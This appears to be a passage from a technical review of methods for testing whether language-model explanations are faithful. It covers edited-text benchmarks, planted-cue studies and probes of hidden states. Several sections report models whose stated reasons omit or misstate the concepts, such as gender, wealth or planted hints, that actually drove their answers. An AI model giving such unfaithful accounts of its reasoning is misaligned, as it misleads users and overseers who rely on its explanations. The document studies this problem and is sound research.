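The researchers also tested sentiment classification on movie reviews. They removed the word each method ranked highest and measured the average change in the probability of the original sentiment.

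| How the word was chosen | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP, which scores all words | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| ConceptX, best version | 0.297 | 0.253 |
| By asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 |

TokenSHAP did better on Gemma. Amara and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's reliance on words such as "not", which ConceptX can overlook. Asking GPT-4o mini worked best for both.

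But the probabilities in the table come from a separate RoBERTa sentiment classifier, not from Gemma or Mistral. This would explain why GPT-4o mini's score is the same in both columns, since neither Gemma nor Mistral chose the word or judged the result. The test shows that the edits changed the sentiment of the sentences, but not that they changed the labels Gemma and Mistral would give. Testing that would require running the edited sentences through the model that labelled the originals.

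## Testing both kinds of explanation with edited texts

A direct way to check an explanation is to change one concept in a text, rerun the classifier and compare the two outputs. Researchers have used this test on both explanations drawn from hidden states and models' stated reasons.

### The effect of a concept

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output for text $x$, such as a star rating or the probability of each label. Let $x_{c \to c'}$ be a version of the text in which one concept has changed from $c$ to $c'$. The individual causal concept effect is the change in output for one text, and the average causal concept effect is its mean over $N$ texts:

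$$\text{individual}(x) = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x), \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{individual}(x_i)$$

Suppose a classifier predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and someone rewrites three reviews so that the food is good instead of bad.

| Review | Rating before | Rating after | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | +1 |

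The average effect is +2, so "Good food adds two stars" is exactly right as a global explanation. As a local explanation, it is off by one star for reviews B and C. An average can also hide a concept's influence. If a change adds two stars to half of the reviews and takes two away from the other half, its average effect is zero.

The hard part is getting the edited text, because nobody can observe the review the same customer would have written after a better meal. Someone has to write it, and the studies differ mainly in who does.

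### CEBaB: edits by people

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews. Each edit changed one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned, and kept everything else the same. The full collection contains 15,089 texts, and five workers rated each one. For 99% of the edits that had a target, most raters agreed that the edited concept had the intended value.

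The table gives the average effect, in stars, of changing a concept from negative to positive. One column uses the ratings people gave and the other uses the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT classifier.

| Concept | People's ratings | Classifier's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The classifier responded more strongly to service and ambiance than people did. An explanation based on how people judge restaurants would sound plausible but understate how much both affected the classifier.

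Abraham and colleagues then measured how accurately several explanation methods predicted the change in the classifier's output when a review was edited. A simple baseline did best. It finds another real review with the concept values intended for the edited review, and subtracts the classifier's output on the original from its output on that other review. Concept activation vectors and ConceptSHAP did worse. Only two methods matched the baseline on any measure. One repeatedly erases a concept's directions from the hidden states, and the other fits a simple model to the concept labels.

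However, part of the gap may come from the baseline's extra information. It was given the intended change in the concept and predicted values for all four concepts, whereas concept activation vectors and ConceptSHAP were given neither.

### LIBERTy: edits from a causal graph

You can change what a restaurant review says about the food without changing what it says about the noise. Concepts in a job application are harder to change separately, because an applicant's age affects how much experience they can have. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by simulating the process that produces the text, using a causal graph of which concepts influence which and a formula for each concept.

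In their simulated interviews with nurses, for example, a nurse's department depends partly on gender and race:

$$\text{department} = \mathrm{round}(0.5 \times \text{gender} + 0.4 \times \text{race} + 0.4 + \text{noise})$$

Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. For an African American man with a noise value of 0.8, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. If the nurse is instead a woman and the noise stays the same, the formula gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so she works in intensive care.

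GPT-4o writes the original interview from the concept values, a template and a few invented facts about the nurse. It then writes the edited interview from the new values, using the same template and facts and always choosing the most likely next token so that chance doesn't add differences. The department changes along with gender, so the measured effect of gender includes the effect of the department. CEBaB's edits instead hold other concepts fixed.

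The three datasets each have roughly 900 to 1,300 test pairs, with texts of more than 300 words on average. The first uses the nurse interviews to predict whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The second uses posts in the style of a medical forum to choose between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The third uses personal statements to grade job applicants. Toker and colleagues based the graphs on a study of nurses in Minnesota, known links between symptoms and diseases, and patterns in US labour statistics.

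They explained five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 model on the simulated texts, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o classified the texts from a prompt alone.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Toker and colleagues score explanations in two ways. One, error distance, compares the explanation's predicted change in the label probabilities with the actual change. It averages three measures of the difference, based on the direction of the change, its size, and both together. A perfect explanation scores 0.

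Order-faithfulness checks only whether the explanation ranks concept changes correctly. For two changes to the same text, let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the actual effects and $\hat E_1$ and $\hat E_2$ the explanation's estimates. The score is the share of labels $k$ for which

$$\operatorname{sign}(E_{1k} - E_{2k}) = \operatorname{sign}(\hat E_{1k} - \hat E_{2k})$$

Suppose more education raises the probability of the top grade by 0.30 and changing the age raises it by 0.10. An explanation that estimates these effects as 0.90 and 0.20 has large errors but the right order. One that estimates 0.15 and 0.20 is closer on education and equally far off on age, but has the wrong order. Order-faithfulness suits methods whose scores have no natural unit. A random ranking would be right about half the time. A method can do worse if it often gives the same estimate to two changes with different effects.

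### Which methods came closest

The comparison covers four kinds of method:

- **Linear erasure** uses LEACE, which removes the linear information about a concept from the hidden states, and measures how the output changes.
- **Concept attribution** combines ConceptSHAP with concept activation vectors and gives each concept one score for the whole dataset.
- **Counterfactual generation** has another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the text, and runs the classifier on the result.
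- **Matching** searches existing texts for the three most similar ones that already have the new concept value, and compares the classifier's outputs on them with its output on the original.

The versions of matching differ in how they measure similarity. The table's last column averages the reported scores for the three fine-tuned classifiers, because concept attribution was run only on those.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness, single texts | Order-faithfulness, whole dataset |
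|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on a fine-tuned model's hidden states | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Matching on sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Matching on hidden states without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Linear erasure (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
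| Concept attribution | – | – | 0.41 |

Linear erasure needs a concept that can be absent, such as a symptom, so Toker and colleagues used it only on the disease task and the fine-tuned classifiers. On the same task and classifiers, the best matching method had an average error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79, so a difference in task difficulty doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

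In this table, the two methods that use the explained classifier's own hidden states, linear erasure and concept attribution, did poorly. The best method also uses hidden states, but they come from a separate DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task. It needs only the outputs of the classifier it explains.

The best method also scores higher when the two models are alike. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 when the explained classifier was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.70 when it was GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, matching on ordinary sentence embeddings reached 0.67. The best average scores still leave much room for improvement. Toker and colleagues listed the three most important concepts for three combinations of task and classifier, and every method they compared missed at least one.

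The poor result for counterfactual generation is surprising because Gat and colleagues had found that it beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that a language model edits a short review much as a person would, so its edits resemble CEBaB's reference texts. In LIBERTy, the reference text also includes the changes that follow from the edit, and Gemini has to predict these changes.

The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. An auditor who wants to know whether the word "female" lowered an applicant's grade needs an edit that changes only that word. Someone who wants to know what grade the applicant would have received as a woman, with any resulting differences in education and experience, needs LIBERTy's version. Matching has an advantage on the second question here because its candidate texts come from the same simulation as the reference texts.

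Counterfactual generation might also have done slightly better with another prompt. In a trial on job applications, the prompt that Toker and colleagues chose for the main experiments had an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54. One of the alternatives had an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each classifier responds to a concept. The sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in all the label probabilities, so a shift of 10 percentage points of probability from one label to another counts as 0.2. The "simulation" column gives the effect of the concept on the correct label in the causal graph.

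| Task and concept | Simulation | Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications: race | 0.636 | 0.522 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Job applications: gender | 0.369 | 0.361 | 0.208 | 0.283 |
| Job applications: age | 0.913 | 0.503 | 0.355 | 0.397 |
| Workplace violence: race | 0.484 | 0.691 | 0.724 | 0.224 |
| Workplace violence: gender | 1.271 | 1.314 | 0.594 | 0.227 |
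| Workplace violence: age | 1.154 | 1.045 | 0.300 | 0.226 |

GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the study, was less sensitive than the simulation in five of the six rows. Toker and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it to give less weight to demographic details. That is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. GPT-4o had never been trained on the simulated data, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce the simulated effects. It was also less sensitive than the simulation to an applicant's certificates (0.227 against 0.599), which are not demographic, and more sensitive to race in the violence task.

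Llama's scores in that task are between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts. This similarity could mean Llama was mostly responding to changes in wording, since GPT-4o writes each edited interview from scratch. Rewriting the interviews without changing any concept would show how much of the sensitivity comes from wording alone.

### Planted cues and known rules

The simplest way to test stated reasons is to add a cue that influences the model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the cue. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used several such cues, including a suggested answer attributed to an expert. Researchers have since counted how often a model acknowledges a cue when adding it switched the model's answer to the suggested one.

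In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also depend on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer may not learn about the cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) found that, across 15 models, reasoning less often recorded a decision to follow a user's preference when the preference was implied rather than stated.

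*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested whether a model could state the whole rule behind its labels, whereas a planted cue tests whether an explanation includes one particular cause. The paper's dataset, ArticulateRules, contains strings of five words or digits, which a model labels "True" or "False" according to a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model is given labelled examples and must classify new strings, including some made harder by misspellings or changed capital letters. It must then state the rule in response to a separate prompt.

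GPT-3 was fine-tuned until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and tricky strings correctly on ten rules, but it then failed to state any of those rules correctly. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still scored 0% at stating seven of the ten and above 15% on only one. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three rules it classified best.

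Sherburn and colleagues point out that success on this test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The prompt that asks for the rule also contains labelled examples, so a model could infer the rule from them without any access to how it had classified the strings. Failure is more informative, although GPT-3 may have struggled partly because it was poor at following instructions.

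### Walk the Talk: comparing effects with reasons

Real texts contain many things that could affect a model's answer, and nobody knows in advance which of them do. In *Walk the Talk*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how much each concept they can find in a question affects the answer, and compare this with how often the model's explanations cite that concept.

In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose Candidate A 26% of the time when A was a man and B a woman. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose A 70% of the time. It explained its choices by citing skills, traits and age, but never gender.

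The full method automates this comparison. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, then edits the question to remove or replace one concept at a time. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of concept $C$ is the average difference between the answers before and after the edits:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

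$C'$ is the set of alternative values. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the nurse question, a change from 26% to 70% gives a divergence of about 0.42, while a change from 26% to 30% would give only 0.004.

The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason, also as judged by GPT-4o. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across a question's concepts. It is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the model's answer and omit the ones that don't. Because a single question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues stabilize the estimates with a statistical model that shares information between questions.

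They tested three models on 30 questions from a version of the social-bias test BBQ and 30 medical exam questions that describe a patient. The table gives the scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

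GPT-3.5 had the highest score on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man checking the oven temperature at a bake sale and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, and its explanations cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03. The explanations never cited the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

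When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. It had explained its cautious answer by saying that the question was ambiguous, but the question was just as ambiguous after the edit. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations hid the influence of safety training, which makes models reluctant to judge people described by social group. GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias in more cases. An organisation might reasonably worry more about GPT-3.5's omissions, even though GPT-3.5 has the higher faithfulness score.

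In a medical question about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, Claude's explanations cited her vital signs every time, although these had an effect of only 0.07 on its answers. The explanations never cited her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept, 0.32. A doctor using them to check Claude's reasoning would have focused on her vital signs and missed the importance of her mental status.

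A correlation can be misleading when no concept matters much. On the bake-sale question, each of the three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, to two decimal places. Claude still scored 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00, but that score must depend on tiny differences between the effects. The score is useful only if the effects differ enough to be worth explaining.

### What newer models do

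In 2026, stated reasons still often leave out concepts that change the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the Walk the Talk measure to small open models. On 100 BBQ questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma-4-12B 0.62. These scores can't show whether models have improved since 2025, because the researchers reworded the questions and measured effects differently. For Qwen3.5-27B, explanations more often cited a concept that had too little effect (25 cases) than left out one with a large effect (12 cases).

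Scores were much lower on factual questions with a planted hint, at 0.27 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.34 for Gemma. The researchers picked questions where the hint changed the answer, so low scores were likely. In a separate count, explanations gave the hint as a reason in 22.5% of cases for Qwen and 12.0% for Gemma.

Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion moved the two measures in opposite directions. Qwen's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.48, but the share of explanations that acknowledged the hint fell from 22.5% to 1.9%. One likely reason is that the instruction reduced the hint's influence on most questions, which raises the correlation, but also made the models less likely to mention the hint when it did change the answer.

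Luo and colleagues also tried to make models' answers fit their explanations. They asked the model for an answer and an explanation, deleted every concept that the model didn't cite as an influence, and asked again. On the hinted questions, this raised the correlation to 0.87 for Qwen and 0.92 for Gemma. On BBQ, it raised Gemma's score from 0.62 to 0.82 but barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's, because that model cited different concepts each time. The method can remove a hidden influence from the final answer, but it doesn't explain the original answer.

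In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences on decisions about people that nobody had specified in advance. A language model read a few applications and proposed concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, it then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the concept and one with less, and the tested model accepted or rejected each version. The researchers flagged a concept if it made a statistically significant difference to the acceptance rate and the tested model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

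Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the flagged concepts changed acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender effects all favoured women, and the race and ethnicity effects all favoured minority applicants. In one loan application, changing a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but called it too serious to overlook in one response and acceptable given the applicant's other strengths in the other.

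These effects are compatible with GPT-4o's low sensitivity in LIBERTy. Its score of 0.208 for gender in job applications corresponds to moving about 10 percentage points of probability between grades, regardless of direction. A model with that score could easily still favour one group by a net 3 points, which would affect many people across thousands of applications.

Models also differ in how openly they discuss such details. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok sometimes mentioned race only to call it irrelevant, and the study still counted this as citing it, so a high rate of mentions doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the concept's effect correctly.

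### Objections to edited texts

All these tests assume that an edit changes only the intended concept, or only that concept and its consequences. This is hard to ensure even with careful checks. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to look for edits that changed something else as well, and this check rejected 42% of the candidate concepts. In Luo and colleagues' early BBQ edits, the editing model often mixed up which answer referred to which person, so the researchers renamed everyone "Person 1" and "Person 2". If an edit changes an applicant's name to signal ethnicity, the new name may also signal age or class, so the measured effect may not be due to ethnicity alone.

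The edited text may also fail to express the intended concept. People who checked LIBERTy's texts could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. This could lower every classifier's sensitivity to an applicant's race or gender, but it can't fully explain GPT-4o's low scores, because the fine-tuned classifiers responded more strongly to the same texts.

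Edited texts can also be unnatural, and a classifier may respond to the oddness of a text as well as to the concept. For example, the loan application in which religion changed Claude's decision combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which Arcuschin and colleagues themselves call unlikely. Matton and colleagues deleted clinical values instead of changing them, because it is hard to judge what a slightly different test result implies. But a patient's case without vital signs is also unusual, and the model may treat their absence as information.

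Changing one concept at a time can also miss concepts whose effects depend on each other. ConceptSHAP addresses this problem by evaluating sets of concepts. If a comment contains both an insult and a threat, and either is enough for the label "toxic", removing only one doesn't change the label. The test would then count both as irrelevant, even though an explanation that cites them would be correct. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,023 for ten concepts.

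LIBERTy's data are synthetic, which Toker and colleagues defend on the grounds that the benchmark measures how a classifier responds to texts, not how the world works. This is a sound reason to use simulated job applications, since an explanation can still be right or wrong about how a classifier responds to them. But people choosing a method for real texts also need to know whether the same method would do best there, and the opposite results for counterfactual generation on CEBaB and LIBERTy show that the ranking can change with the benchmark. GPT-4o also wrote all of LIBERTy's texts and was one of the classifiers tested on them, so its results as a classifier may not carry over to texts written by people.

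### Why the scores can't be ranked against each other

The best method in LIBERTy has an order-faithfulness of 0.74, and GPT-3.5's explanations in Walk the Talk have a faithfulness score of 0.75. The two scores measure different things. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons that an explanation gets right, so guessing gives about 0.5, whereas the Walk the Talk score is a correlation, so guessing gives about 0.

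LIBERTy and Walk the Talk also set different tasks. LIBERTy gives an explanation method a list of concepts and a specific change, and the method must estimate the change's effect. In Walk the Talk, a model gives its reasons without knowing which concepts the researchers will test, and its score depends on how often it mentions each one. The model could get credit for citing a concept even if it described the effect in the wrong direction.

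Both studies used GPT-4o, but one had it grade job applicants, diagnose diseases and predict workplace violence, while the other had it answer stereotype and medical exam questions. To compare the two kinds of explanation fairly, researchers would have to use the same classifier, texts and edits for both, and ask the model to estimate the effect of each edit in the same form as the other methods.

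## Checking a model's stated reasons against its hidden states

Tests with edited texts examine only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so an explanation can pass them and still misdescribe how the model arrived at the label. Other tests compare the explanation with the model's hidden states, or at least with measurements of which parts of the text the model relied on.

### Attribution agreement

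If a model labels a comment toxic because of an insult, the insult should influence both the label and the explanation. Tests of attribution agreement check whether the same parts of the input influence both. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) hid the words that most influenced a model's explanation. The model's labels were less accurate than when random words were hidden, though hiding the words that most influenced the label reduced accuracy further.

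Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned the idea into a score called CC-SHAP. They compute a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each input token $j$, which measures how much the token contributes to an output, and rescale it:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

For the label, this calculation gives a list of ratios, $C_P$. For the explanation, CC-SHAP repeats the calculation for every word the model writes and averages the results into a second list, $C_E$. The CC-SHAP score is the cosine similarity of $C_P$ and $C_E$.

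If an insult, a slang word and the rest of a comment have ratios of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the label, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the explanation, the score is 0.26. Identical ratios would give 1. On a three-label task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average scores of 11 models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the labels and explanations depended on quite different parts of the input.

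The score does not account for the explanation's meaning. A model has to use the insult to generate "the insult played no part", so that explanation could get a high score even if the insult was the real cause.

The result also depends on how one measures influence. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, replaced Shapley values with activation patching. They run the model on the original text and save its hidden states, then run it on a changed text that should get a different answer. Finally, they rerun the changed text with one saved hidden state put back in. That state's effect is the amount by which this raises the probability of the original output:

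$$\text{effect} = p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{changed}}$$

Repeating this for every token and layer gives one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is again the cosine similarity between the two grids.

On common-sense questions, where 100 means perfect agreement, CC-SHAP gave the chat version of Gemma-2 9B a score of 89 and the 27B version only 15. Patching gave them 39 and 37. Yeo and colleagues favour patching because of a separate test in which they changed the words that made a statement illogical. Patching rated those words as more important than the rest nearly 95% of the time, compared with 12% for Shapley values. However, patching works by swapping those same words, so part of its advantage comes from how the test was set up.

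### Consistent is not the same as faithful

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency is whether a model's label and explanation fit together. They consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could use one set of parameters to choose the label and another to write the explanation, and both could respond to the same words.

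They also ran existing tests on the same models and texts. On the sentence task, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. Some tests cover post-hoc explanations and others cover chains of thought, but the range for chains of thought alone was still 1% to 58%. GPT-2 scored 0% on three tests and 100% on two because its answers hardly responded to any edit, and an unchanged answer counts as faithful in some tests and unfaithful in others.

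*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that language models can change their answers after trivial edits, such as a missing comma, and can explain the same answer differently between runs. A test based on one edit to the text and one explanation may mostly measure this instability.

### NeuroFaith, step by step

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tests each reason a model gives for its answer against the model's hidden states. The paper applies this method to news articles and contract clauses. The model first labels a text and then explains the label. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the explanation against a predefined list of concepts, such as "financial markets". For each concept present in the text, it judges whether the explanation gives that concept as a reason for the label.

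The researchers then build a direction $v_\ell$ for each concept at each layer, using the difference in means at the text's last token. They keep the layers where this direction detects the concept with an F1 above 60%. At all of these layers, they subtract the direction with a strength $\lambda$ that rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \lambda v_\ell$$

This gives 11 values for the probability $p$ of the original label, and they fit a straight line through them:

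$$p(\lambda) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda$$

They set the slope $\beta_1$ to zero if it isn't statistically significant at the 1% level. The faithfulness score is the share of the $n$ named concepts that matter:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{concept } i \text{ matters}]$$

An explanation that names three concepts, two of which matter, scores 0.67.

In the toy toxicity classifier, the example comment has a margin of 1.1, so the probability of "toxic" is 75%. Gradually removing the insult lowers the probability to 57% at half strength and 38% at full strength, a slope of about −0.37. Removing the slang lowers it only to 65%, a slope of about −0.10.

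Bhan and colleagues call this step erasure, but it subtracts the same amount from every text, so it is closer to steering with a negative strength. If a text has only a trace of the concept, the subtraction can leave a negative amount. The edits can also add up, because each layer builds on the hidden state from the layer before.

### A missing minus sign

Removing a concept that supports the label should lower the label's probability, so the slope should be negative. For small $\lambda$, the approximation used for steering gives

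$$\beta_1 \approx -\,v \cdot \nabla p$$

However, the January 2026 version of the paper defines a concept's importance as $\beta_1$ itself and counts the concept if $\beta_1$ is positive. Taken literally, this rule counts only concepts whose removal makes the label more likely.

This is probably a notation error, because the paper also describes a version that scores concepts by $v \cdot \nabla p$ and applies the same rule, correctly in that case. The examples also fit the intended meaning. In the results for Gemma-2 2B, "companies" often appears in unfaithful explanations of the label "world". Removing a business concept should make "world" more likely, so the literal rule would tend to count "companies" as important. If the code follows the literal rule, the published scores measure nearly the opposite of faithfulness.

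### Results on news and contracts

AG News has four labels: world, sport, business, and science and technology. Ledgar has four types of contract clause, including amendments and terminations. The table separates explanations of correct labels from explanations of wrong ones.

| Model | AG News: accuracy | Faithfulness, correct labels | Faithfulness, wrong labels | Ledgar: accuracy | Faithfulness, correct labels | Faithfulness, wrong labels |
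|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 86.5% | 54.6% | 65.1% | 40.3% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 88.7% | 96.0% | 92.3% | 59.7% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 88.9% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 58.1% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

The scores range from 31.6% to 96.0%, with no consistent trend with model size. On AG News, the 9B Gemma model did best and the 2B model did worst. On Ledgar, the score for correct labels fell slightly with each increase in size.

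Bhan and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may give more faithful explanations. Mistral's results on Ledgar fit this suggestion, since it had the highest accuracy and the highest faithfulness scores. But on AG News it was the least accurate model and still came second in faithfulness. The two larger Gemma models had almost the same accuracy on AG News, yet their faithfulness scores for correct labels differed by 22 points.

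In two cases, explanations of wrong labels scored higher than explanations of correct ones. The larger gap was for Gemma-2 2B on AG News (65.1% against 54.6%). A model can explain a wrong label faithfully, for example by citing an article's mentions of companies when those mentions led it to choose "business". But the figure for wrong labels is less certain, since it comes from at most 13.5% of the texts, and the paper gives no margins of error.

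Comparisons between models are also shaky. For each model, the researchers kept only texts whose concepts they could detect in its hidden states, so the models' scores may cover different texts and concepts.

### What the score leaves out

NeuroFaith doesn't penalize a model for leaving out a reason. In the toy example, an explanation that cites only slang scores 100%, because removing the slang lowers the probability a little. The calculation leaves out the insult, even though the comment would not be toxic without it.

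*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studies whether models correctly report which pieces of supplied information influenced their answers. It separately counts omissions, where the model didn't cite a piece that influenced its answer, and false attributions, where it cited a piece that had no influence. NeuroFaith measures only false attributions, so a model could score well by naming one safe reason each time, such as "sports events" for every sports article. Matton and colleagues' correlation covers every concept they found in a question, so omissions lower it.

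NeuroFaith also misses some false attributions. Qwen checks only concepts that are in the text, so the method doesn't penalize a model for citing an insult that the comment doesn't contain. It also ignores reasons outside its predefined list of concepts. For Gemma-2 27B, the AG News concepts in the paper include only two about technology, "advancements in computing" and "technological trends", and none about biology or medicine. If a model's stated reason for labelling an article "science and technology" is a fossil discovery, the method has no direction for testing that reason.

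The significance test doesn't filter out trivial effects. With 11 points, a slope is significant at the 1% level if the line accounts for about 54% of the variation in the probabilities. The probabilities usually form a smooth curve because they come from the same model and text at gradually increasing strengths. Almost any steady fall therefore passes, and a concept that lowers the probability from 90.0% to 89.5% can count as much as one that lowers it to 20%.

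### The need for a random baseline

A score of 55% is hard to interpret because the test is so easy to pass. Subtracting a random direction would lower the label's probability about half the time, so even meaningless directions might score close to 50%. Five of the 16 scores in the table are between 50% and 60%, and two are below 50%.

The highest scores may come from detecting the label rather than the individual concepts. For Gemma-2 27B, "sports events", "athletic competitions" and "jargon specific to the sport" are all easiest to detect at the same late layer, with F1 scores of 85.4%, 85.5% and 85.4%, as one would expect if all three directions mostly represented the label "sport". In that case, subtracting any of them would lower the probability of "sport", and an explanation would get credit for naming any of the three concepts.

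A fairer baseline, which Bhan and colleagues do not report, would run the same test on an equal number of concepts picked at random from those that are in the text but not in the explanation. If the named concepts scored 96%, a score of 94% for the random ones would mean the explanation revealed almost nothing about which concepts mattered, while a score of 50% would make the 96% strong evidence in the explanation's favour.

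### Detecting and steering faithfulness

Running NeuroFaith on every explanation is slow, so Bhan and colleagues also trained a probe to detect unfaithful explanations. To build it, they took the model's hidden states at the end of the text containing both the answer and the explanation. They subtracted the average for explanations with a score of 0 from the average for those with a score of 1, excluding explanations with scores in between. The probe classified explanations with F1 scores of 61.1% to 74.5%, depending on the model and task.

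That may not be much better than guessing. If half of the explanations are faithful and F1 measures how well the probe finds the faithful ones, a probe that calls every explanation faithful gets an F1 of 67%. The probe also learns from NeuroFaith's scores, so it can learn NeuroFaith's mistakes.

There is little sign of one general direction for faithfulness. The AG News probe reached an F1 of 63.1% on Ledgar for Gemma-2 27B, but only 45.3% and 42.2% for the two smaller Gemma models. A third direction, taken from factual questions that need two steps to answer, had a cosine similarity of up to 0.28 with the AG News direction in the 27B model. But its strongest similarity to the Ledgar direction was −0.37, so those two directions are partly opposed.

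The researchers tried steering only on two-step questions, not on classification. To name the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, for example, a model can first work out that her spouse is Noam Chomsky. For this question, NeuroFaith counts the model's explanation as faithful if the spouse it names also appears in the output of Patchscopes, a method for describing hidden states in words. The model answered correctly, but its explanation named the wrong spouse before steering and Noam Chomsky afterward.

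Adding the faithfulness direction made 8.7% to 11.1% of unfaithful explanations faithful across the three Gemma models. Subtracting a direction for hallucination did nearly as well, at 8.5% to 10.0%, and subtracting one for deceptiveness changed about 4%.

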